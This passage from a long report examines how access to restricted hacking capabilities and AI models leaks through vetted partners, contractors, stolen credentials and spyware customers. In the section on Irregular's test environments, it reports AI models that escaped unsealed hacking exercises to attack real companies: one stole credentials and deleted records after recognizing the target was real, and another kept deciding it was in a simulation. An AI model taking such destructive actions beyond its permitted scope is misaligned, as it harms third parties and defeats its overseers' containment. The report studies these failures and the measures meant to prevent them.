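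Some of that evidence was genetic and linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. Their committee found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI also relied on other evidence, including the hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings.

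A separate panel, made up largely of psychiatrists, later examined Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. It found that his history should have disqualified him from his clearance, and that the people responsible for it could have found the warnings if they had followed up. If the panel is right, the Army's mistake was partly a false acceptance, and a better check at the beginning might have kept Ivins out. It's hard to see what a better check in 2016 would have found about Williams.

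Repeated suitability checks are meant to cover both situations by reviewing a person's conduct, health and finances for as long as they have access. The select agent program already requires this continuing review for the most dangerous pathogens. The panel's findings are the best argument for it in this section, but the panel already knew which scientist the FBI had accused when it began reviewing the file. Testing whether the same warning signs predict harm would also require the files of scientists with similar troubles who never harmed anyone.

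Reviews of approved people will probably flag many who are innocent. Suppose a program has 5,000 approved people, one of whom is selling secrets, and a yearly review has an 80% chance of flagging the seller and a 3% chance of flagging anyone else. It will flag about 150 innocent people a year. That is tolerable if being flagged leads to a conversation. But if it ends careers, the effect is disastrous, because staff will hide depression they might otherwise have had treated. In Williams's case, a financial review might have worked better than a psychological one. His pay reached more than $775,000 in 2024, which could explain much of his expensive living, but a reviewer could at least have asked where the money for the house came from.

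### What Microsoft tells its partners

A company can pass a check honestly and still leak, either through one employee or by its own decision. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), the early-warning scheme for security vendors, has the longest public record of this problem. Microsoft started it in 2008 because attackers were studying each new patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attacking customers who hadn't installed the patch.

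The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) puts the number of partners at around 100. Most heard about a flaw 24 hours before the patch, but a smaller group that Microsoft had vetted could hear up to two weeks before. The notices contained technical details, instructions for triggering the flaw and "proof-of-concept" code, which demonstrates that an attack works. Security vendors need something like this to test their products, but it also gives a hacker a large part of an exploit while every customer is still vulnerable.

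Partners sign a non-disclosure agreement, and their contracts forbid them to take part in attacks. But neither lets Microsoft see what happens inside a partner after a notice arrives. If details of a flaw leak, Microsoft may be unable to tell whether the source was a dishonest engineer, dishonest management, or an intruder on the partner's network.

### The leak that Microsoft confirmed

In March 2012 Microsoft patched a critical flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Yunsun Wee, a director in the company's security division, acknowledged that the code appeared to match what MAPP partners had received (Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*). Microsoft knew of no public code that let an attacker run programs on a victim's computer, which would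 have been much worse.

Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized his work in the code. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, he had given his findings to the Zero Day Initiative, a program that collects flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, but the program denied leaking them. The public code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, so the copy must have passed through Microsoft, and suspicion fell on its partners.

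In May Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company. Microsoft said that DPTech had breached its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had strengthened its own controls (Wee (2012), in *MAPP Update*). It would not explain how it had identified the company or exactly what the company had done, according to Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*. Microsoft's finding of a breach is firm, but it is not known whether DPTech meant to help attackers or somebody there was careless.

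The 2012 leak is the best evidence in MAPP's history for using marked copies, which carry a hidden sign of where they came from. The known markers identified Microsoft rather than DPTech, so investigators could use them to trace the leak only as far as the program. To identify the partner, a provider can give each one a slightly different copy, with a changed variable name or a reordered list, and compare any leaked version with its records. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft did this in 2012.

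Marked copies work only if the leaked copy turns up and the leaker hasn't rewritten it. DPTech's material appeared on the open internet within days, but a partner that described a flaw to an intelligence officer in conversation would leave no copy to compare. Marking may therefore deter or catch careless partners much better than it catches spies. AI companies could already do something similar. A provider that keeps its customers' conversations could search them for an exploit that surfaces later, though the search would be harder if the thief had edited the code.

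### Suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025

Attacks since the confirmed leak have been more serious, but the evidence that partners leaked is weaker. In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of organizations through flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group it calls Hafnium. AppleInsider's *Microsoft probing if Exchange attack is inside job, Feds shoring up security* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was investigating whether proof-of-concept code had leaked from MAPP, on purpose or by accident. Microsoft looked into at least two Chinese partners, according to Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak*.

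Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Weighs Fixes to Code-Sharing Plan After Suspected Leak* (2021) cites six people familiar with the matter who said that by April 2021 Microsoft was reconsidering how and when it shared data with at least some of the program's 81 participants. Microsoft has not publicly named a company or confirmed that a leak occurred. Whatever it changed in 2021, Chinese partners could still receive proof-of-concept code in 2025.

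In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization, to breach more than 400 agencies and companies. These included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The suspicion of a leak is based mostly on the dates of the alerts to partners and the start of the attacks. Red Hot Cyber (2025), a security news site, gave the dates of the alerts, and ProPublica reported Microsoft's finding about when the attacks began.

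| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | A Vietnamese researcher demonstrates the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin |
| June 24 | First alert to MAPP partners |
| July 3 | Second alert |
| July 7 | Third alert; earliest attacks that Microsoft has found |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases a patch, which attackers later get around |
| Late July | Attacks become widespread; Microsoft investigates a possible MAPP leak |

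The first attacks came a day before the patch, so the attackers can't have learned about the flaw by studying the patch. Microsoft identified three groups exploiting the flaw and ties two of them to the Chinese state. Experts told The Wire China that the timing and the simultaneous attacks were telltale signs of a leak. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative also believed that a partner had leaked information, according to Red Hot Cyber.

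They may well be right, but the attackers could also have found the flaw independently, or details of the May demonstration could have got out some other way. Microsoft's spokesperson spoke of "multiple working theories on the cause" and did not comment on what the investigation had found. A leak also doesn't explain all of the damage, most of which seems to have come in the second half of July, after the patch was public and anyone could study it to look for a way around it.

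If there was a leak, the June 24 alert is more troubling than the last one, on July 7, because an attacker who learned of the flaw then would have needed a working exploit within hours. June 24 was exactly two weeks before the patch, and Microsoft reserved that much notice for its smaller, more carefully vetted group. A leak would then most likely have come from one of the partners Microsoft trusted most.

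### When the law requires a partner to tell

The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP in 2025. China introduced rules in 2021 that, according to the publication, require industry to report every software flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, has found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can see these reports.

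A Chinese partner that learns of a flaw from Microsoft must keep it confidential under its contract but, on this reading of the rules, must disclose it under Chinese law. It may lose its membership if it breaks the contract, but breaking the law could bring trouble with the authorities that regulate its whole business. Vetting partners for honesty and respect for the law doesn't help, because it selects those most likely to obey the disclosure law.

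It is less clear than much of the commentary suggests that the rules compel a MAPP partner to report flaws it learns about from Microsoft, because a partner that reads about a flaw in a notice hasn't discovered it in the usual sense. If they do, the effect depends on how much notice the partner gets. A firm with 24 hours' notice that waited the full 48 hours allowed would report the flaw a day after the patch came out, when the report would be of little use to attackers. A firm with two weeks' notice would have to report it about twelve days before the patch.

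The companies also face pressures other than legal duties. Twelve of the 19 are official "technical support units" for the Ministry of State Security's vulnerability database. Ten of those are in the top tier and must submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. A company that is short of its quota has a reason to submit flaws it learned about from Microsoft. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, says that firms have reportedly received payment for their contributions. Natto Thoughts, a newsletter on Chinese hacking, describes the companies as caught between MAPP's secrecy requirements and domestic policies that encourage or require disclosure.

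The evidence that the state passes such reports on to hackers is circumstantial but fairly consistent. The security company Recorded Future concluded in 2017 that the ministry had probably given serious flaws to its hacking teams and delayed publishing them. Microsoft noted in 2022 that Chinese attackers were using more previously unknown flaws after the reporting rule took effect. Leaked messages from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show executives discussing whether they could get details of a flaw from the police ministry. None of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a MAPP notice through a government office to an attack.

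AI programs could face a more direct version of the problem. A partner with access to a strong hacking model can find flaws in other companies' software itself, without being told about them. A Chinese partner, or a multinational's research team in China, would plainly have discovered those flaws, so the reporting rule would seem to apply to every one, however loyal the team was to the AI company.

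### Sharing less, and sharing later

In July 2025, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These partners now get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patch, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The affected companies remain members. In mid-2026, Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs among its partners.

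A great advantage of this approach is that Microsoft doesn't need to find out who leaked. Because it is based on a specific legal duty, it is also more clearly connected to the risk than the Commerce Department's brief ban on all foreign access to Anthropic's models. Only companies that cannot be forced to report keep their early notices, so the others have nothing worth reporting before the patch. But the rule doesn't prevent leaks by a disloyal employee at an American or European partner, who still receives everything early.

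Logically, the measure almost has to reduce the harm from these partners, but it is hard to show that it has. The public record contains three episodes of known or suspected leaks in MAPP's first 17 years, or about one every six years. At that rate, there would be a better than three in four chance of no new episode between August 2025 and December 2026 even if the reform did nothing. Microsoft could learn something sooner by checking how often attackers use a flaw between the first alert and the patch, and whether that has changed since July 2025.

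Cary called the change "fantastic", since Chinese partners have to respond to their government's incentives. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, had argued shortly before that it was still good to have Chinese firms in the program because it gave the United States a better view of what China could do. But he also complained that there seemed to have been little investigation into which partners were behaving responsibly. Microsoft's new terms apply equally to every partner in China, regardless of how responsibly it has behaved.

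Customers of the affected companies, such as a hospital in Chengdu that relies on a Chinese antivirus product, now get protection later, even if the company never leaked anything. The delay is also more harmful than it would have been a few years ago. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026), a post on the blog for its own security product, warns that AI lets attackers turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours. According to Microsoft, customers leave 38% of critical exposures addressed by its monthly patches unfixed for more than five days.

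## Weak security at partners and their contractors

Outsiders can gain access to a restricted model even when the partner is honest and its staff are loyal. Partners reach the model through employee accounts, API keys (long passwords that let a program connect to the model) and sometimes systems that a contractor runs. Anyone who takes over one of these gets the partner's access. They may not need to breach the provider's own network, because their requests appear to come from an approved partner.

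### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing. They had gained access on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the program. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source who feared reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the forum was a Discord channel where people gather information about unreleased AI models. The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

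SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used this person's credentials. Details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI, also helped the group work out where to find the new model.

Press accounts don't make clear whether the contractor's employee was approved to use Mythos Preview. An approved employee would have been an insider who passed the access on. If the employee wasn't approved, the system verified the login without checking which models it covered. This seems more likely, because someone with approval would hardly have needed to guess where the model was.

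Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that attackers breached Mercor through a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Anthropic requires new Glasswing partners to meet its security standards, but a check on a partner would not normally cover the software used by a recruiting firm such as Mercor.

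Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. It did not confirm that the access happened, although the live demonstration is hard to explain otherwise.

The only account of what the group did with the model comes from the group itself. Its members reportedly described themselves as curious and said they had used Mythos Preview for simple jobs such as making websites, and never for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware presents the simple jobs as a way to keep Anthropic from noticing. That explanation is less reassuring, because people who avoid hacking requests for fear of losing their access could start making them once they expect to lose it anyway.

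The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic does not seem to have said since then when it shut the group out, how many people had used the model, or whether its records support the group's story. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a long August post about the company's defenses, does not mention the incident.

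David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also assumed that China had got in. He may be right about China, but a member of the forum already had a contractor's login, and a foreign intelligence agency would first have to obtain one.

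A similar suspicion about Mythos 5 surfaced in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) relayed a report that the White House had restricted Anthropic's models partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. A later Tom's Hardware account focuses on SK Telecom, a South Korean carrier that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing, and its parent group's business interests in China. Those concerns are about Anthropic's choice of partner, and neither account establishes that anyone stole a login.

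### Attacks on METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a much fuller account of a theft (METR, 2026). It often works with models before their release, so its keys are worth stealing. In March 2026, attackers took one and used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. The key was on a personal server where a researcher had been running AI agents. The server was open to the internet behind a login page, but the researcher had used AI to write the application, and a bug in it disabled the login without warning.

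METR was slow to notice because it regularly runs very large evaluations, so heavy use and strange error messages looked normal. The AI developer had also provided the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key. A Glasswing partner could easily be in the same position. Anthropic gave the program's members $100 million in usage credits, and a company that has a model search all its code for flaws will generate heavy traffic.

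The stolen key worked only for models that were already public. METR keeps keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, behind further barriers, and this researcher had none of those keys. The researcher's mistake therefore let the thief use a lot of computing but didn't expose a restricted model.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weak points, tried passwords that might have leaked elsewhere, and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR shut down nearly all of its public services while it investigated.

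During the same period METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished test results. The database should have held only results from less sensitive models, but some output from restricted ones had got into it. An independent researcher found the opening and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it too, and considers it highly unlikely that they got the restricted material. METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary material had limited the damage in March, but by May it had failed in this database.

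### Hacking exercises connected to the internet

Some test environments at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had a working internet connection when they should have been sealed, and models that were supposed to be practicing on fictional companies attacked real ones.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic removes its usual filters for such tests to measure everything the model can do, so the environment has to contain the model. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and neither company noticed.

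Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found six affected runs in three incidents. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is not very useful as an estimate of risk because Anthropic did not report how many runs had an open connection.

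The first search also missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, dating from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | Response to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet analyzed in depth by September |
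| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran; got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

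In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behavior on real networks. But vetted partners already use Mythos 5.1, and a rate near 30% is far too high for them to rely on the model to catch their mistakes.

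In its August post, Anthropic described its internal security as "not a contributing factor". That is fair of its network, since nobody broke into it and the models had no need to break out of it. But Anthropic also admitted in the post that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Irregular left the connection open, but Anthropic had supplied a model without filters and had not checked that the environment was sealed.

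Other developers had trusted the same partner. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another of these developers. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Google later confirmed three intrusions from May. Google said its model had stopped each time after determining that the systems were real.

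Four of the largest AI companies therefore shared a weak point, and the others' use of Irregular was poor evidence that it was safe. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Semafor's source said that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

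Closing the connection would not prevent every accident of this kind. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It listed some systems as off limits but did not explain how the models could use the rest of the internet. OpenAI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the exercise, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

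Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, to verify this before every evaluation, and to store API keys outside the test environment. Testers should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another one. Their instructions should state what is off limits, and a monitor should end any run that violates those limits.

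These rules cover organizations that run cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing equivalent practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. A bank that asks the model to attack a copy of its payment system could have the same accident as Irregular if the copy is still connected to the real one.

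### The trade in stolen accounts

Criminals already sell access to ordinary AI accounts, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the normal price. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes how malicious software on a victim's computer collects API keys and session tokens. A session token keeps a user logged in between visits, so a thief who copies one to another computer can use the account without entering the password or passing the second login check.

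Kirk's team at Okta, a company that sells login security, examined one batch of stolen data released in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of working session tokens for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. The token count overstates the number of AI accounts, because it includes general logins for companies such as Google and Microsoft. But the losses can be large, and one organization owed nearly $1 million before it discovered and contained the fraud.

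Resellers often combine stolen access with other sources. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found services in China that use stolen credentials and sometimes give customers a different model from the one they paid for. Other services collect free trials and promotional credits. One such service had nearly 900 active users, according to Kirk.

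There seems to be no public case of anyone selling a vetted account for Daybreak, Glasswing or the Cyber Verification Program. Most buyers in this market want cheap use of a good model, and a vetted account is no better for that than any other. But the lack of a known case is weak evidence that thieves don't have such accounts. The software that steals tokens takes whatever is on the machine, and a seller with thousands of tokens may not realize that one belongs to a vetted security researcher. A seller who did realize it would have good reason to use the account quietly or sell it privately. An open advertisement for vetted access wouldn't prove that the seller had it, because sellers in this market lie about which model they are providing.

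### Keys, projects and addresses

OpenAI gave existing individual Daybreak users until October 1, 2026 to register the physical security key it now requires. The key's secret never leaves the device, so a thief can't trick the owner into typing it into a fake website. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* notes that the key also protects an account whose password has leaked. But the key protects only the login, so it doesn't stop a thief who steals the session token afterwards, or an owner who logs in and hands the computer to a friend.

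People who register a physical key with OpenAI don't have to use it every time they log in. They can keep other passkeys, which are digital credentials that replace passwords, including passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager. These passkeys also resist fake websites, but some can be copied between devices, so an attacker who takes over the password manager may not need the physical key.

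Account recovery is stricter. A user who has lost every login method needs a recovery key saved earlier and must then wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass the process, so an impostor cannot gain access by persuading them.

The rule covers only individuals, nearly all of whom have the weaker Blue access. OpenAI's public instructions give much less detail about how organizations' employees must log in, and outsiders can't tell how demanding OpenAI's security check for GPT-6 Cyber is.

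OpenAI requires companies whose programs connect directly to the models to use a dedicated project, a separate workspace with its own keys. The default project is not eligible, and only an owner of the whole organization can enable Daybreak for another project. A key stolen from the company's customer-service chatbot would therefore not give access to Daybreak's models, much as METR's stolen key didn't give access to restricted ones. But this doesn't protect against a key stolen from the Daybreak project itself, and an attacker who takes over an owner's account could enable Daybreak for a new project.

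For direct connections to GPT-6 Cyber, the list of approved network addresses stops a thief in another country from using a stolen key on a home computer. Of the three measures, the list is the most useful against the trade that Kirk describes, since resellers need stolen keys to work from their own machines. It fails if the attacker is inside the partner's network and can send requests from there.

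An address list might not have helped with Mythos Preview either. Anthropic located the suspected access in a vendor's environment. If the group's requests passed through the vendor's computers, they would have come from an address that Anthropic had good reason to approve. The vendor would have needed its own restrictions on who could connect and which models each login could use.

None of these three measures would have prevented the accidents at Irregular, because an approved tester was using the models and the open connection was between the models and the internet. To prevent such accidents, the partner has to block outgoing traffic, and someone has to read the transcripts for signs that a model has reached the internet anyway. Anthropic found the open connections by reading transcripts, about six months after the earliest known incident.

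## Approved customers who go beyond the approved purpose

A police force that buys phone-hacking software to catch kidnappers can also use it on a reporter who has embarrassed a minister. Most of the vetting happens before the sale, but the customer picks its targets afterward and can pick ones the seller never had in mind. This can happen even when the seller has identified the customer correctly, the customer has a lawful use for the tool, and nobody has stolen a login or sold a copy.

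The best evidence on this problem comes from companies that sell spyware, software that secretly copies messages and files from a phone or computer. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed some of these companies' customers and internal arguments.

### How spyware sellers vet

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold a program called Remote Control System that could infect a phone or computer remotely, and said it sold only to governments. In March 2015, Hacking Team (2015) told a human rights organization that it reviewed a client's public record before selling, put its conditions in the contract, and sold under the oversight of Italy's economics ministry. If a client misused the software, the company could suspend support, which would quickly make the system ineffective.

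Selling only to governments makes customers fairly easy to identify, but governments have the most reason to spy on journalists and political opponents. An export licence adds a check by the seller's own state, which normally considers the destination and the agency rather than individual targets.

An end-use promise addresses the problem more directly. In a second letter, Hacking Team (2015) said its contracts required clients to affirm that they would use the software only lawfully and not for military purposes. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* describes an end-user certificate that voided the contract's obligations if there was evidence of human rights abuse.

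Hacking Team relied on regular reports from the law firm Bird & Bird for advice on where it could legally sell. The Intercept (2015) reported that the lawyers also summarized what human rights groups had said about client countries, but described this as "not entailing any legal assessment on our part". In 2013 the company asked about Bahrain, which human rights groups had criticized since pro-democracy protests began there in 2011. The lawyers found no restrictions on the export but noted that the European Union had repeatedly observed violations of free expression. Bahrain's defense ministry bought the software that year.

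### Buyers that a broker never meets

A spyware company can withhold updates, which its customer needs because phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware depends on. An exploit broker may sell a single piece of code and have nothing left to withhold.

*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, distinguishes brokers from resellers. Brokers, such as the Russian firm that bought Peter Williams's stolen tools, usually trade in single components. Resellers package a whole product with training and technical support.

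Researchers who find a valuable flaw often don't know anyone in government who could buy it. DeSombre Bernsen consulted about thirty experts for *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025) and found that these researchers normally sell to middlemen, who may sell to other middlemen. The final buyer often can't tell who found the flaw, and the researcher can't tell how many governments ended up with it. She said on a Lawfare podcast that sellers "don't necessarily know who will end up using" their work.

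A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000 and the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. Industry members told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10% to 15%. At 15% a sale, the price would reach $750,000 only after about fifteen sales, so some brokers presumably add far more. A broker who makes that much by knowing both the seller and the buyer has a good reason to keep them from meeting.

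Other intermediaries help buyers and sellers get around the rules, and they can do so even if each company in the chain checks the next one. Bangladesh bans direct trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. The spyware company Quadream set up its own reseller to promote its products outside Israel and avoid European export controls. In Mexico, resellers of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware wrote vague and misleading contracts that concealed the product and its maker.

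Both studies rely heavily on anonymous interviews because few of these deals leave public records. The market is large, and an earlier survey, Atlantic Council (2025), covered 561 entities in 46 countries, including investors as well as sellers.

Roberts and colleagues want governments to make brokers and resellers disclose their suppliers, investors, subcontractors and parent companies. That would help a licensing officer see who is in a supply chain, but the officer still wouldn't know whose phone the final buyer intends to break into, because the buyer may not have decided yet.

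### Hacking Team

In July 2015, hackers published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, documents and code. The company's customers included agencies in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. Privacy International counted customers in at least 45 countries.

Sudan's intelligence service paid Hacking Team €960,000 in 2012, although The Washington Times (2015) reported that the company had said it never sold to countries blacklisted by the European Union, NATO or the United States. Sudan was under a UN arms embargo, but it was unclear whether spyware counted as arms. Marietje Schaake, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the sale violated sanctions, while UN investigators wrote only that the software "may potentially" be covered, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

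Hacking Team ignored the investigators' questions for months. It cut Sudan off in November 2014 and then replied that it was not currently selling there. A lawyer advising the company thought the law should treat it "like a sandwich vendor". Shepherd reported in *Hacking Team data leak 'reveals links to Sudan and Russia'* that an internal customer list marked Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported".

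Hacking Team arguably should have refused to sell to Sudan at all, but the problem with Ethiopia was mainly whom it targeted. Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency had been a customer since at least 2011, and nothing prohibited the sale. In 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that the agency had apparently tried to infect the computers of journalists at Ethiopian Satellite Television, a station run largely by Ethiopians abroad. In March 2015 Citizen Lab reported another attempt, against the station's managing director, Neamin Zeleke.

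Hacking Team seems to have investigated the second report only by sending the agency a short email asking it to explain. The agency replied that Zeleke was a leader of Ginbot 7, an opposition party that Ethiopia had declared a terrorist group, and was therefore not a journalist. The company's chief operating officer concluded that the Ethiopians seemed "compliant with their own law". Hacking Team later wrote that it "could not demonstrate violations of the contract". This was probably right, because the contract required lawful use and the customer's own government decided what was lawful.

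Some executives wanted to drop Ethiopia, but mostly because the agency had been clumsy in spying on journalists. It had reused an email address from an earlier attack, which helped Citizen Lab trace it and drew attention to software that other customers needed to keep secret. The operations chief favored closing the account but added that "700k is a relevant sum". The company suspended Ethiopia, then reinstated its licence, and in May responded to the misuse by proposing a new contract that would sell the agency more training and supervision.

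Hacking Team told its critics that it had suspended Ethiopia as a customer in the fall of 2014 and ended the relationship in early 2015, and that the leaked files left out phone calls and meetings. Vincenzetti (2015), the company's chief executive, also said the software had been critical in Italian cases against criminals and terrorists. But Human Rights Watch (2015) found that the Ethiopians still had access after March 2015, on a temporary licence, and were negotiating a contract worth at least $700,000 in April. Their earlier licence had run out by the time of the leak and the new contract was unfinished, which looks more like an interrupted sale than a decision to end the relationship.

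Vincenzetti also told an Italian newspaper that the company "can't in any way know" what its product is used for, according to Vice. He denied a source's claim that Hacking Team had a backdoor into customers' systems and could have shut them down itself. But Human Rights Watch found that staff repeatedly asked Ethiopian officials about their intended targets so they could help with the attacks, for example by making a message more convincing. There was no sign that anyone used the answers to look for abuse.

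In the fall of 2014, Italy's economic development ministry briefly froze all of Hacking Team's exports, citing possible "internal repression". Vincenzetti warned that the company had about €2 million and was spending €500,000 a month. Hacking Team asked its Italian customers for help, including the prime minister's office and the military police, who relied on its products, and the ministry revoked the order in November. By April 2015 the company no longer needed approval for each deal because it had a single licence covering every country in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls.

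### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies for fighting crime and terrorism. In May 2019 it used a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature to install the spyware on about 1,400 devices. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said the targets were in 20 countries and included journalists and human rights activists, according to Engadget's *Court reduces damages Meta will get from spyware maker NSO Group*. Some of the targets may have been genuine criminal suspects, so not all 1,400 cases were necessarily abuses. Pegasus users also targeted journalists at El Faro, an independent news organization in Central America, who were not obvious targets for counterterrorism work.

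In 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List after concluding that the company had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and officials. According to The Record, listed companies face strict licensing rules for buying American goods and technology, as well as damage to their reputations. The listing did not take Pegasus away from the agencies that already had it. NSO objected that its technology supported American security, and said it had ended contracts with agencies that misused its products. Without the names of those agencies, outsiders can't judge how bad the misuse was or how long NSO took to act. Roberts and colleagues found no concrete details about customers in NSO's 2025 transparency report either.

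WhatsApp sued in 2019 and mostly won, but with much less money at the end than the jury had awarded.

| Date | Step in the WhatsApp case |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Judge Phyllis Hamilton finds NSO liable for the hacking |
| May 2025 | A jury awards $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages |
| October 2025 | Hamilton cuts the punitive damages to about $4 million and bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users |
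| June 2026 | WhatsApp alleges new attacks and asks Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt |
| October 2026 | Hamilton refuses |

The jury's punitive award was about 376 times the compensatory damages. Judge Hamilton reduced it to nine times because she found that NSO's behavior fell short of a "particularly egregious" standard (Chapman, 2025). The ban could be the heavier penalty, since NSO had argued that such an order would "force it out of business", according to SecurityWeek.

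The case was about how NSO got into the phones, which it did by sending messages through WhatsApp's servers in violation of WhatsApp's terms of service. It did not settle whether NSO's customers had chosen proper targets. The El Faro journalists brought their own suit against NSO, which a federal court dismissed on September 30, 2026. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

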